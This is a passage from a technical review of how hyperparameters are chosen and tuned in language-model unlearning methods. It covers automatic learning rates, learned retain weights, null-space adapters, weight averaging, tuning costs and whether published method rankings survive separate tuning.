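To set the learning rate, the program measures the retain loss at the current weights and one step to either side, at $\theta+\eta g$ and $\theta-\eta g$. It fits a parabola through the three values $L_0$, $L_+$ and $L_-$, and moves to the lowest point:

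$$\eta_{\text{new}} = \eta\,\frac{L_+-L_-}{2\,(L_+-2L_0+L_-)}$$

For example, losses of 0.13, 0.10 and 0.08 at $\theta+\eta g$, $\theta$ and $\theta-\eta g$ give a new learning rate 2.5 times the old one. The program repeats this every ten steps, which adds less than 10% to the computation.

The forget loss is not used to choose the learning rate, since ascent has no best step size and a larger step always looks better. The speed of forgetting therefore depends on the retain data. If the model already fits that data almost perfectly, $g_r$ is close to zero, and so is the learning rate, even if much is left to forget.

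Jin and colleagues compared the automatic learning rate with fixed rates from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴, using NGDiff on Phi-1.5 and TOFU's 10% set. The model forgot too little at 10⁻⁵, and at 10⁻⁴ its overlap with the correct retain answers fell from 100% to around 50%. The automatic rate kept 75% of the overlap and removed nearly all verbatim recall. During training, the automatic rate rose from 5 × 10⁻⁵ to about 2 × 10⁻⁴, twice the highest fixed rate. Apparently a rate can be harmful early in a run and safe later, which wouldn't show up in a sweep of fixed rates.

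They also gave the automatic rate to other methods. LossNorm, one of the rivals, divides each loss by its own size.

| Method | Verbatim recall, fixed → automatic | Retained overlap, fixed → automatic |
|---|---|---|
| GradDiff, λ = 9 | 0.81 → 0.20 | 0.99 → 0.42 |
| GradDiff, λ = 1 | 0.03 → 0.00 | 0.31 → 0.03 |
| LossNorm | 0.43 → 0.23 | 0.75 → 0.73 |
| NGDiff | 0.02 → 0.01 | 0.61 → 0.75 |

The automatic learning rate made GradDiff damage the model much more, so it does not help every method. Normalising the gradients, as NGDiff does, seems to matter more. At fixed learning rates, NGDiff retained twice as much performance as GradDiff with λ = 1, for about the same forgetting.

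Jin and colleagues compared NGDiff with other methods more fairly than most comparisons do. They used the same three fixed learning rates for every method and, on Phi-1.5, tested GradDiff across the full range of loss weights. NGDiff did better than GradDiff at every weight tested. On other models they tried GradDiff only at λ = 0.11, 1 and 9, leaving out 2 and 4, which worked well for Wang and colleagues on Llama. Their formula for NPO has no retain loss, which probably explains why Phi-1.5 retained nothing after unlearning with NPO.

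NGDiff did not work well in every test. On TOFU with Falcon-1B, it kept 43% of the overlap, less than LossNorm's 52%. On the news articles in MUSE, its score on retained questions fell from 0.39 to 0.03 with Falcon-1B and from 0.37 to 0.001 with Phi-1.5. Despite these drops, Jin and colleagues write that NGDiff "still performs well" on these two models. Phi-1.5 had hardly memorised the articles before unlearning (its verbatim recall was 0.018), so there was little to gain from unlearning them.

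### A retain weight learned during training

Atil, Gupta and Passonneau (2026), in *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions*, change RMU in two ways. They replace its squared distances with cosine losses:

$$L_f = 1-\cos\big(h_\theta(x),\,c\,u\big), \qquad L_r = 1-\cos\big(h_\theta(x),\,h_0(x)\big)$$

Cosine similarity does not depend on vector length, so the steering coefficient $c$ cancels out and needs no tuning. The two losses also share a common scale, since each stays between 0 and 2 per token. This handles the choice of $c$ more simply than the length-based rule in Adaptive RMU.

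The other change is to learn λ with REINFORCE, a reinforcement learning algorithm that tries out values and makes those with better results more likely. According to the paper, the algorithm moves λ in whatever direction lowers the total loss. Taken literally, this would gradually remove the protection, because the retain loss is never negative and so, for any given model, a smaller λ always gives a lower total. The learned values did not all shrink to zero, so the outcome may depend on the starting value, the length of the run or details of the reward that the description omits.

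Atil and colleagues do not report a sweep of fixed λ values to compare with the learned ones. Their combined score multiplies forgetting by general ability after correcting both for guessing. The final λ in the table comes from separate runs that targeted toxic language.

| Model | Unmodified | RMU | Adaptive RMU | Learned λ | Final λ, toxicity runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.00 | 43 |
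| Mistral-7B | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.00 | 0.43 | 78 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 5.7 |
| Olmo3-7B | 0.27 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.41 |

The first four score columns cover hazardous knowledge in WMDP. The learned λ gave the best score on three models, but a score of zero on Llama means general ability fell to guessing level. The RMU scores also look low. Kolbeinsson and colleagues found settings for the closely related Llama-3-8B that would score about 0.40 on this measure, compared with 0.29 for RMU here. A grid search may therefore beat the learned weight on Llama models.

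The learned values of λ differ by a factor of 190. Atil and colleagues decided to learn λ because they had seen its best value vary a lot between models and datasets, so a wide spread is expected. But part of the spread could come from the scale of their toxicity loss. The loss is a squared dot product, so it grows with the length of the activations, which varies from model to model.

That loss also requires choosing more layers. For toxicity, Atil and colleagues updated nine layers at different depths. On Llama, updating one or two layers had little effect, while updating three or more generally reduced toxicity further. The choice of layers mattered nearly as much as the number of layers.

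### Updates confined to unused directions

Nullify protects retained knowledge by removing the directions that retained questions use. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* applies a similar idea to adapters, small matrices inserted after the feed-forward part of six or seven middle layers, depending on the model. Let $H_r$ hold an adapter's input activations for all retained text. Each eigenvalue of $H_rH_r^\top$ measures how much those activations use one direction. The method keeps the directions whose eigenvalue is below a threshold γ and builds a matrix $N$ that projects onto them. For an adapter change $E$ confined to these directions, so that $E = EN$,

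$$\lVert E H_r\rVert \le \sqrt{\gamma}\,\lVert E\rVert$$

A smaller γ gives stronger protection but leaves fewer directions for forgetting. If the forget text uses none of the remaining directions, no allowed change can affect it.

Within this space, the method pushes forget-set activations towards target activations opposite to those that would make the original answers more likely. A ridge penalty keeps the change small. An exact formula gives the best adapter, so this step needs no learning rate or number of epochs, although computing the targets still requires gradient descent.

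The paper varied γ over a factor of 100 with Phi-1.5 on TOFU's 1% forget set. Lowering γ from 0.01 to 0.001 weakened forgetting and left utility nearly unchanged. Raising it to 0.1 brought almost no extra forgetting and reduced utility. At the chosen value of 0.01, Forget Quality was 0.054, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. With 40 questions, Forget Quality can take only certain values, and the next one down is about 0.03, so γ = 0.001 misses the threshold. 0.01 may therefore be the only value shown to work.

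The threshold γ is also absolute. The eigenvalues add up over all retained tokens, so doubling the retained text roughly doubles them, and fewer directions pass. As written, the method needs a new γ whenever the size of the retain set changes. Nullify's rule avoids this by keeping a fixed share of the directions.

The adapter layers also had to be tuned. With adapters in layers 1–6, both forgetting and utility were poor, and in layers 18–23 the model kept its utility but forgot little. Layers 10–15 did best. On the 5% forget set, a stronger ridge penalty preserved more but reduced forgetting. With the chosen penalty, Model Utility fell by just 0.02, but Forget Quality was only 3 × 10⁻⁷. Like a bounded loss, the projection seems to protect utility partly by leaving some of the targeted knowledge in place.

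The paper used a grid search to tune its own method but used published settings, where available, for competing methods. This probably hurt RMU's results. After unlearning with RMU, Zephyr-7B still answered 41% of the biology questions and 30% of the cybersecurity questions correctly, compared with 37% and 34% after the new method. Dang and colleagues used RMU on the same model and reduced both scores to 29%, lower than either method's scores in this paper.

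### Settings removed and settings added

| Method | No longer chosen by hand | Still chosen | Added |
|---|---|---|---|
| JensUn | – | learning rate, epochs, λ | refusal wording |
| UNDIAL | – | learning rate, epochs, λ | β |
| Bounded adapters | – | learning rate, epochs, λ, LoRA rank | bounding function, ω |
| NGDiff | learning rate, λ | epochs | starting rate, how often to update it |
| RMU with learned λ | λ, c | learning rate, epochs, layer | learning rate for λ |
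| Null-space adapters | learning rate and epochs for the final update, λ | layers | γ, ridge penalty, settings for building the targets |

An added setting adds little burden if almost any value works, as seems true of JensUn's refusal wording. A projection threshold that depends on the amount of retained text is more of a burden. The null-space adapters may be faster to fit than a fine-tuned model, but they still need a search over γ, the penalty and the layers.

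NGDiff and the learned λ replace manual choices with automatic ones, and both collapsed on at least one model. Having fewer settings is then a disadvantage. If GradDiff damages a model, the developer can raise λ or lower the learning rate. With NGDiff, the obvious options are to stop earlier or override the automatic rate, which brings back the tuning the method was meant to avoid.

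## Whether tuned settings carry over, and what tuning costs

Developers who have tuned an unlearning method once may not be able to reuse the settings on the next model or deletion request. In the earlier sweeps, the best retain weight shifted with the size of the forget set, and good values for RMU differed between models. If developers have to find new settings each time, the compute required for unlearning includes the whole search.

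### Seven runs, then about six more

*UnlearningSoup*, from September 2026, addresses the compute that tuning requires. The team tuned seven methods on TOFU with six Llama and Qwen models, allowing seven training runs for each combination of method and model. They varied the learning rate from 5 × 10⁻⁶ to 2 × 10⁻⁵, λ from 0.2 to 1, the constants inside each loss, and the random seed. For WMDP and MUSE, they started from the best TOFU settings and added five more runs, for a total of six on each benchmark.

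One paper concludes that tuned settings often fail to transfer. Its run counts are weak evidence for this because the researchers fixed them in advance. The paper also reports that starting from the TOFU settings generally led to suitable values faster than starting from scratch, so old settings seem to be a useful first guess.

Qwen2.5-1.5B over-unlearned more than Llama-3.2-1B with the same settings on TOFU's 10% forget set. The Qwen models were closer to the edge of the region where test scores are good, though they had not collapsed.

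### Why the training loss is a poor guide

Tuning would be easier if the training loss showed when to stop. To check, the team trained models on Llama-3.2-1B with different seeds and learning rates, and scored weighted averages of these models and the original. Their score, the deviation, combines Extraction Strength on the forget set ($F$) and on retained data ($R$):

$$D = 100\sqrt{F^2+(1-R)^2}$$

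The ideal deviation is zero, and the original model scores about 98 because it has forgotten nothing. As the weights moved away from the original, the training loss changed steadily in one direction, while the deviation first fell and then rose. The pattern was the same with ROUGE in place of Extraction Strength. With NPO and WGA, the test scores changed rapidly even when the loss changed little.

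The developer has to test models to see whether they are still improving, but testing is quick. One GradDiff run on Llama-3.2-1B takes 10.5 minutes, a full evaluation takes 2.7 minutes, and measuring Extraction Strength alone takes about three seconds.

### Averaging weights instead of retuning

The remedy in *UnlearningSoup* replaces most of the training runs with cheap tests. The developer trains two models, $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$, at the method's default settings with different seeds. If $\theta_1$ has the lower deviation, a binary-style search looks for the best mixture of $\theta_1$ and the original model $\theta_0$. A second search then mixes that result with $\theta_2$:

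$$\theta = s\big[(1-t)\,\theta_0+t\,\theta_1\big]+(1-s)\,\theta_2$$

For example, with $t = 0.75$ and $s = 0.5$, the final weights are 12.5% original, 37.5% $\theta_1$ and 50% $\theta_2$. The first search resembles the model mixing that Wang and colleagues use for calibration, but here the developer looks for the mixture with the best overall score and deploys it.

For GradDiff on Llama-3.2-1B, this takes 0.40 GPU-hours (24 minutes), compared with 1.27 for the seven tuning runs. The two training runs take 21 of the 24 minutes, so nearly all the saving comes from training two models instead of seven. If every candidate gets a full evaluation, the saving falls from 69% to 51%. On WMDP and MUSE, where the team had no quick substitute for the full evaluation, the saving is about 60%.

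The choice of the two models made little difference in the one case the team tested, GradDiff on Llama-3.2-3B. Final scores ranged from 7.69 to 7.78 out of ten across two seeds, two learning rates and two values of λ. The number of search steps mattered more. The deviation fell from 46 with two steps per search to 29 with three and 25 with four, and a fifth step brought no improvement.

To explain why averaging works, the team treats the test score as a bowl-shaped function of the weights. The excess risk is the score's height above its lowest achievable value, and it equals half the squared deviation of the weights from the point where that value occurs. Suppose two models have equal excess risk, and the cosine between their errors is $\rho$, with each direction weighted by its effect on the test score. Their midpoint then has $(1+\rho)/2$ times the excess risk of either model, which is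 75% for $\rho = 0.5$ and 25% for $\rho = -0.5$. Averaging cancels the errors that differ between runs and keeps those they share.

Mixing with the original model helps when unlearning has gone too far. If $\varphi$ is the angle between the actual weight change and the ideal one, the best mixture leaves a fraction $1-\cos^2\varphi$ of the original model's excess risk. That is 19% for a cosine of 0.9, but 99% for a cosine of 0.1, as one might expect after a collapse, because undoing the damage also undoes the forgetting. If both trained models have forgotten too little, no average of them will forget enough.

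A second version is for developers who have already tuned. It averages the existing models, giving better ones more weight, and drops any model that makes the average worse. For GradDiff on Llama-3.2-1B, this raised the score from 6.12 to 7.49 with less than 1% extra compute. Most of the improvement seems to come from dropping models. On Qwen2.5-7B, a plain average of all seven models scored 5.98, a plain average without the dropped models scored 6.95, and the full method scored 7.11.

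### What averaging does to the order of methods

On Llama-3.2-1B and TOFU's 10% set, GradDiff trails SimNPO 6.12 to 6.89 after tuning but leads 7.36 to 7.10 after the two-model search. Their order also flips on Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-3B, but not on the other three models. BS-T, a method from Li and colleagues that also suppresses likely alternatives to the forgotten answer, ranks first on all six models both before and after averaging.

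These scores need careful interpretation because each is the root mean square of two scores out of ten, one for erasing and one for retention. This formula favors models that do much better on one than the other. The unmodified Llama-3.2-1B gets 5.22 although it has forgotten nothing, and a model with perfect erasing and zero retention would get 7.07, more than the tuned SimNPO. After averaging, GradDiff has 8.8 for erasing and 5.6 for retention, and SimNPO has 7.6 and 6.6. GradDiff leads under the root mean square, but a harmonic mean puts SimNPO ahead by 7.04 to 6.81.

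GradDiff also stays far behind on language quality. GPT-4o rated the answers to forget-set questions on fluency, on whether they were relevant refusals, on invented claims and on how well they avoided the truth. Averaging raised GradDiff from 0.23 to 1.02 out of ten and SimNPO from 4.98 to 6.13. In one example on Llama-3.1-8B, GradDiff answered a question about an invented author's parents with a string of punctuation marks before averaging and by repeating the word "Author" afterwards. Averaging can also bring back unlearned knowledge. On the same question, the tuned SimNPO model gave a wrong answer, while the averaged one described the father as a paramedic and the mother as a lawyer, as the original model had memorised.

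The gain from averaging depends on how well the individual runs were tuned, and the GradDiff runs were tuned poorly. The best of the seven runs on Llama-3.2-1B kept only 17% of the original Extraction Strength on retained data, and its deviation was 84, not much better than the untouched model's 98. The averaged model kept 64%. But *Learning What to Forget* reports that a wider search on the same model and forget set found a GradDiff model that kept 89%, with 15% of the forget score left. That model used a λ of 6.7, whereas the grid in *UnlearningSoup* stops at 1. *UnlearningSoup* calls λ a forget weight in its list of settings but applies it to the retain loss in its formula. The heavy damage suggests that the formula is right, so averaging may have repaired damage that a larger λ would have prevented.

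The team names four limits. The good region that separate runs share may be weaker with other architectures or training recipes. The method selects among unlearned models, so their quality limits how well it can do. It needs test scores at every step, so it takes more compute when the tests do. The experiments also cover a limited range of models and benchmarks, none of them very large.

### Searching on a small model first

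*Learning What to Forget* (June 2026) limits tuning differently, by assuming that some settings transfer and retuning only the rest. The paper introduces ATWU, a method that learns which tokens in the forget set to unlearn, and compares it with eight other methods.

The team first ran 50 trials per method on TOFU, using a one-billion-parameter Llama model and the 10% forget set. An adaptive search chose the learning rate, the loss weights and the method's own constants, starting from the values its inventors recommend. The team then reused these settings on an eight-billion-parameter model and retuned only the learning rate, with five trials between a fifth and five times the old value. This assumes λ, β and even RMU's layer carry over to the larger model.

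The RWKU search used a 3.8-billion-parameter Phi-3 model and started from the final TOFU settings. It ran 20 one-epoch trials with the learning rate fixed, then five trials of the full five epochs that varied only the learning rate. The table shows the results, with the paper's pairs of loss weights expressed as the ratio λ and learning rates in units of 10⁻⁶.

| Method | Rate, TOFU, 1B | Rate, TOFU, 8B | Rate, RWKU | λ, TOFU | λ, RWKU |
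|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GradDiff | 19 | 19 | 1.2 | 6.7 | 6.7 |
| DPO with refusals | 23 | 31 | 12 | 0.04 | 23 |
| NPO | 26 | 26 | 26 | 34 | 0.13 |
| SimNPO | 21 | 29 | 21 | 0.86 | 0.19 |
| JensUn | 40 | 27 | 1.5 | 0.96 | 3.9 |
| WGA | 16 | 16 | 1.5 | 0.68 | 0.08 |
| SatImp | 20 | 20 | 4.5 | 0.56 | 0.09 |
| ATWU | 20 | 15 | 1.8 | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| RMU | 49 | 221 | – | 1.9 | – |

Learning rates transferred well between the two Llama models. For four methods, no other trial beat the transferred rate, and for four more, the best rate changed by a factor of 1.5 or less. Five trials across a 25-fold range of learning rates can't locate the best rate precisely, but they would probably have revealed a large shift.

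RMU is the exception, as its best learning rate rose by a factor of 4.5. The new rate is close to the top of the range searched, so the true best may be higher still. The search had chosen layer 4 on a 16-layer model, and the team kept that layer on a 32-layer model. They also kept the steering coefficient, although activation lengths differ between models. The higher learning rate may compensate for settings that did not transfer.

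Much less carried over from TOFU to RWKU. Only GradDiff kept its loss weights. NPO's λ fell by a factor of about 260, and DPO's rose by a factor of almost 580. Some of this change is surely noise, since the search picks a new value even if it scores only slightly better than the old one in a single run. The loss weights also come from one-epoch runs, but the final runs last five epochs, and a balance that suits a short run may not suit a long one.

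The lower learning rates on RWKU follow a finding by Singh and colleagues that GradDiff and JensUn need much smaller rates there than on question-answer data to stay stable. The team therefore divided the starting rate by ten for those two methods and for WGA and SatImp, which resemble GradDiff, but did not explain why the smaller rates are needed. One possible reason is that RWKU's forget set consists of paragraphs about famous people, so unlearning lowers the probability of a lot of ordinary prose along with the facts. The model is also different, so the benchmark may not account for the whole change.

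NPO's learning rate stayed the same, perhaps because its gradient weight falls sooner on long texts. If every token becomes 20% less likely, then at β = 0.07, the value chosen for RWKU, the weight falls to 0.63 for a 50-token answer and to 0.08 for a 200-token paragraph. However, the search ranges also created part of the contrast with GradDiff, whose final search stopped at 10⁻⁵, where NPO's range began.

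The training text can greatly affect unlearning even when the model and the target facts stay the same. Peleg and colleagues used NPO to remove the Challenger facts, once with an earlier set of questions and once with their own more varied set. The model retained 96% of the facts after training on the earlier set, compared with 12% after training on the varied one.

Some researchers assume less about whether settings carry over. *LACUNA* (2026), which tests whether unlearning changes the right weights, ran separate grid searches on OLMo models with one and seven billion parameters, and GradDiff ended up with different loss weights on each. It tuned on one task, forgetting driver's licence details while keeping email addresses, so it still relied on those settings carrying over to the other tasks. *Modeling LLM Unlearning as an Asymmetric Two-Task Learning Problem* (2026) varied even the training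 length by benchmark, with 100 steps on WMDP and two epochs on RWKU. It then tuned the learning rate and constants such as NPO's β until the methods forgot roughly the same amount.

### One configuration, three forget sets

*Learning What to Forget* also shows what happens when settings tuned on the 10% forget set are used unchanged on the smaller ones. Its main score starts from the percentage drop in the model's worst-case performance on forget questions and subtracts the percentage loss on retained questions, with a floor of zero. These are the results on the eight-billion-weight model:

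| Method | 1% set | 5% set | 10% set |
|---|---|---|---|
| GradDiff | 2 | 0 | 22 |
| DPO with refusals | 71 | 43 | 45 |
| NPO | 46 | 38 | 43 |
| SimNPO | 48 | 38 | 63 |
| JensUn | 0 | 88 | 88 |
| WGA | 50 | 68 | 62 |
| SatImp | 40 | 73 | 76 |
| ATWU | 50 | 78 | 92 |

All runs last ten epochs with 32 examples per batch, which gives about 125 updates on the 10% set but no more than 20 on the 1% set. On the smallest set, JensUn removed only 5% of the targeted performance, probably because it starts slowly, while DPO did best. A developer who tuned on the largest set and then received a small deletion request would have had poor results with JensUn unless they also raised the number of epochs.

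Training length doesn't fully explain the loss of retained performance. With JensUn, the one-billion-parameter model lost 15% of its retained performance on the 10% set but 97% on the 5% set, which took half as many updates. Each result comes from a single run, so an unlucky seed may be the cause.

### When evaluation costs more than training

The final evaluation in *Learning What to Forget* uses a commercial language model to judge answers to many rephrased questions, which costs about $180 per pass. If that is the price for one model, judging all 50 trials would cost $9,000 per method. The team therefore tuned on a cheap substitute, Extraction Strength on the retained data minus Extraction Strength on the forget set, and used the judge only at the end.

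The substitute measure did not detect some serious failures. On the 8-billion-parameter model and the 10% set, JensUn had a difference of 0.91, close to ATWU's 0.94, but its ordinary text had become highly repetitive and won only 11% of comparisons with the original model. On the smaller model, a variant of UNDIAL that targets nouns scored 0.712 on the substitute, against 0.717 for ATWU, but its judged score was 35, against 78 for ATWU. On RWKU, which needed a different substitute, the team rejected the top-ranked setting for SatImp because it had produced too little forgetting.

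Searching on the small model saves a lot of compute. Both studies train for ten epochs on TOFU with batches of 32, so the run times from *UnlearningSoup* give a rough estimate of the savings. For GradDiff, 50 runs on the small Llama model and five on the large one would take about 12 GPU-hours of training, compared with about 37 for 55 runs on the large one.

### What a full grid costs

Published searches vary widely in size. In *LLM Unlearning Without an Expert Curated Dataset* (2025), the RMU grid has three retain weights, three steering coefficients, two training lengths and four seeds, or 72 runs. Each run lasts at most 100 steps with four examples per batch, so the grid takes less compute than the number of runs suggests. *Model Collapse Is Not a Bug but a Feature in Machine Unlearning* (2025) uses 100 configurations with five seeds, or 500 runs, for every method. Even a search that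 large can cover a narrow range. The ten values of λ in its GradDiff grid all lie between 0.5 and 1.5.

The run times in *UnlearningSoup* make it possible to price a full grid on an eight-billion-weight Llama model with TOFU's 10% forget set. One GradDiff run takes 39.9 minutes to train and 5.0 minutes to evaluate fully. The study lists three learning rates, three values of λ and four seeds:

$$3\times3\times4 = 36 \text{ runs}, \qquad 36\times44.9 \text{ minutes} \approx 27 \text{ GPU-hours}$$

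The seven runs that the team actually used take about five GPU-hours with full evaluation and cover a fifth of that grid. The same calculation for four other methods, using all the values the study lists, gives:

| Method | Runs in the full grid | Minutes per run | GPU-hours | Share covered by seven runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GradDiff | 36 | 44.9 | 27 | 19% |
| NPO | 72 | 76.1 | 91 | 10% |
| WGA | 108 | 47.8 | 86 | 6% |
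| SimNPO | 108 | 60.7 | 109 | 6% |
| SatImp | 324 | 48.3 | 261 | 2% |

NPO takes longer per run, probably because it also needs the original model's probabilities. SatImp's runs are about as fast as WGA's, but its second exponent triples the size of its grid. Giving every method the same number of runs therefore explores GradDiff's settings far more thoroughly than SatImp's. Running all five grids takes about 575 GPU-hours, or three days on the team's eight GPUs, for one model and one forget set.

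## How often a reported winner survives a sweep

Papers that propose an unlearning method usually include a table in which the new method beats the older ones. A short argument casts doubt on many of these tables:

1. Many comparisons train every method with the same settings.
2. Methods work over different ranges of settings.
3. The winner may therefore be the method that the shared settings happen to suit.

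The argument shows only that a ranking could depend on the hyperparameter settings. To show that it does, someone has to repeat the comparison with different settings but the same model, data and metrics, and get a different ranking.

### How common shared configurations are

The best count of how benchmarks choose hyperparameters covers models that handle both images and text. *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (October 2026) examined eight earlier benchmarks for such models. Five used one configuration for every method, two chose settings for each method, and one did not list its settings. The count may be off by one because the paper's introduction cites PEBench as an example of identical settings, but its table lists PEBench among the benchmarks that chose settings for each method.

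Examples from text-only models are easy to find. *SAEs Can Improve Unlearning* (2025) trained five baselines on MUSE with a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ and a batch size of 32. *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* (2024) trained all its baselines with a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ and a retain weight λ of 1. For its own method, which subtracts the logits of a small assistant model, it used a learning rate of 10⁻³ and a λ of 6.5. The higher learning rate is normal for an assistant trained with LoRA, but setting λ to 1 probably hurt the GradDiff baseline, which did much better with larger values on some TOFU sets.

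Some comparisons mix shared and method-specific settings. *Auditable Unlearning for LLMs* (2026) uses common settings for most of its eleven methods, but trains NPO for ten epochs at 5 × 10⁻⁵ and gradient ascent for two and a half epochs at 10⁻⁵. When Fan and colleagues introduced SimNPO, they took the baselines' settings from the TOFU and MUSE papers. Inherited settings suit the benchmark, but the TOFU paper had used the same learning rate for all its methods.

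Other researchers tune each method separately. *LLM Unlearning via Neural Activation Redirection* (2025) reports that every baseline needed its own learning rate for each model and forget set. The team chose the rate that minimized overlap with the forgotten answers while keeping overlap with the retained answers above about 0.8. The first premise therefore holds for many comparisons but not all.

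### Nine methods, searched separately

*Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* introduces GEMMU, a benchmark that tests the other two steps. It covers 139 real-world concepts (people, landmarks, car brands and fruits) that LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B already know. Each concept has separate training and test examples, in a ratio of five to ten. Some questions come with a picture, and others name the concept in text. The answers are multiple choice, fill-in-the-blank or free text.

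Six of the nine methods are familiar: gradient ascent, GradDiff (called GADiff in the paper), the KL variant (KL Min), refusal training (IDK), NPO and RMU. SCRUB trains the model to move away from the original model's predictions on forget examples and towards them on retain examples. LLMU combines gradient ascent with training on unrelated answers, and MANU removes neurons that matter more for the forget set than for the retain set.

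On LLaVA, the ranking of RMU and KL Min reverses when their shared learning rate changes, even though the model, data and score stay the same. RMU wins clearly at 10⁻⁵, where KL Min appears to do nothing, but KL Min wins by a wide margin at 5 × 10⁻⁵.

The team then tried four to six settings for each method and chose the one with the largest gap between average performance on retained and forgotten training examples. It used the test examples only for the final scores. The table gives the same gap on the test examples, calculated from the paper's detailed results. Before unlearning, the gap was −3.8 points on LLaVA and −1.5 on Qwen.

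| Method | LLaVA: chosen rate | LLaVA: gap | Qwen: chosen rate | Qwen: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GradDiff | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 60.9 | 10⁻⁵ | 53.6 |
| SCRUB | 10⁻⁴ | 31.1 | 10⁻⁴ | 59.0 |
| IDK | 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 34.4 | 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 31.4 |
| KL Min | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 34.0 | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.6 |
| RMU | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 17.9 | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 31.3 |
| MANU | – | 4.2 | – | 21.6 |
| LLMU | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.6 | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.2 |
| Gradient ascent | 10⁻⁶ | 0.0 | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | −0.6 |
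| NPO | 10⁻⁵ | −0.1 | 10⁻⁵ | −1.2 |

GradDiff, one of the oldest methods, ranks first on LLaVA and second on Qwen. The chosen learning rates differ between methods by a factor of 200 on LLaVA and 100 on Qwen, which supports the second premise. In refusal training on the fruit questions with Qwen, rates of 10⁻⁵, 5 × 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁴ left accuracy on the forget set unchanged after eight epochs, and only 2 × 10⁻⁴ lowered it.

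However, the search was too narrow. Of the 16 chosen learning rates, 11 were the highest tested and one was the lowest, so the best rate may often lie outside the range. KL Min's seventh place on Qwen is the most doubtful result, because the highest rate tested there was 2 × 10⁻⁵ and the model forgot almost nothing. On LLaVA, the rate chosen for KL Min was 5 × 10⁻⁵. By contrast, Shkabrii and colleagues widened each method's range until the results ran from barely altered models to the target level of forgetting, and they tested more values wherever small changes had large effects.

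GEMMU also did not search over retain weights, and it swept NPO's β and RMU's steering coefficient only at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵. As the paper describes them, its versions of gradient ascent and NPO have no retain loss. Both damaged the knowledge they were meant to retain about as much as the knowledge they were meant to remove, so NPO's last place is weak evidence of how NPO would perform with a retain loss. All runs used one seed.

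The ranking also depends on how retained performance is scored. On LLaVA, refusal training raised average performance on retained questions from 57% to 71%, presumably because the retain examples taught the model facts or answer formats. If such gains did not count, refusal training would fall from second to third on LLaVA, while GradDiff would still rank first. The retained average also hides GradDiff's losses on multiple-choice questions with pictures, where accuracy fell from 72% to 48% on LLaVA and from 87% to 57% on Qwen.

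GradDiff's large lead on LLaVA comes from the text-only questions. On questions with pictures, its gap is 42.4, against 41.9 for SCRUB and 40.4 for refusal training. The choice of questions also reverses the ranking of RMU and KL Min, even with the same settings. KL Min has the larger gap overall, but RMU has the larger gap on questions with pictures (37 against 16), because it stops the model from recognising the subject but leaves most of the facts about it in place.

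### What GEMMU changed besides the tuning

MANU's original paper reported that MANU beat GradDiff on an earlier benchmark, MLLMU-Bench. On GEMMU, GradDiff beats MANU on both models, but this reversal cannot be attributed entirely to tuning because the benchmarks also differ. MLLMU-Bench uses invented facts that researchers first teach the model, and unlike GEMMU, it does not fully separate training examples from test examples.

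That difference in data affects how hard unlearning is. With NPO at identical settings, knowledge added by fine-tuning fell sharply within the first epoch, while knowledge from pretraining faded much more slowly. A setting that works on invented facts could therefore be too weak to remove real ones.

The paper adds a theoretical reason. Undoing the fine-tuning removes invented facts without any cost to the original model's abilities, but no such earlier model exists for knowledge from pretraining. Suppose the score for the target knowledge has to fall by $\gamma$, and can fall by at most $K$ per unit of distance that the weights move. The weights then have to move at least $\gamma/K$. If the retained score loses at least $\tfrac{\mu}{2}d^2$ over a distance $d$, apart from a possible gain of at most $\varepsilon_0 d$, the loss is at least

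$$\frac{\mu\gamma^2}{2K^2}-\frac{\varepsilon_0\gamma}{K}$$

This is positive when $\varepsilon_0 < \mu\gamma/2K$. The quadratic penalty is a strong assumption, as the paper acknowledges, because it rules out any direction of weight change that would remove only the target.

The team already has most of the runs needed to isolate the effect of tuning. The search includes a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ for every method except MANU, which has no learning rate. Comparing the ranking of the other eight methods at that rate with their tuned ranking would vary only the settings. The paper reports this kind of comparison only for RMU and KL Min.

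*Open-MMUnlearning* (2026) shows that a search can have the same fault as a shared configuration. It trained 150 configurations of ten methods for models that handle images, but it tried only learning rates from 10⁻⁵ to 3 × 10⁻⁵ for gradient ascent, GradDiff, the KL variant, NPO and RMU. Six of the ten rates that GEMMU chose for these five methods lie outside that range. The two studies' values of NPO's β also do not overlap, ranging from 0.6 to 1.2 in one and from 0.025 to 0.4 in the other.

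The number of runs per method in *Open-MMUnlearning* also varies, from three for gradient ascent to 27 for NPO and RMU. If all of a method's settings were equally good and scores varied by chance with standard deviation σ, the best of three runs would on average exceed the true score by 0.85σ and the best of 27 by about 2σ. Rerunning each winner with a new seed and using the new score would remove that advantage.

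### The case for comparing untuned methods

Developers who can do only one run have reason to care about untuned performance, and they may also lack a good score to tune with. Comparing methods under a shared configuration is still a poor guide for them, because nobody has to run NPO at GradDiff's learning rate. A fairer test gives each method the default settings that its inventors recommend.

More generally, the better method can depend on how many runs the developer can afford. Suppose method A scores 0.8 at a tenth of its settings and 0.3 at the rest, while method B always scores 0.6. After $k$ random trials, the expected best score for A is

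$$0.8-0.5\times0.9^{k}$$

B is the better choice for up to eight trials, and A is better from nine onwards. Rankings after one trial and after 27 can both be correct, as long as each is reported with its number of trials. Plotting the expected best score against the number of trials would show both rankings, and researchers who have run a random search already have the data to do this.

### OpenUnlearning's two rankings

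Dorna and colleagues compared eight methods on a one-billion-parameter Llama model and TOFU's 10% forget set. They state that each method had 27 tuning trials, but the grids they print give 27 combinations each for NPO, IdkDPO, AltPO, RMU and UNDIAL, 24 for SimNPO, and 20 each for GradDiff and IdkNLL. SimNPO's count includes a setting, probably a loss weight, that the paper lists under a repeated symbol with values of 0.125 and 0.25.

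GradDiff's smaller number of runs is unlikely to matter much, because the search varies only two of its settings, and 20 runs cover those more finely than 27 runs cover NPO's three. RMU may have had a bigger disadvantage, because its grid does not include λ.

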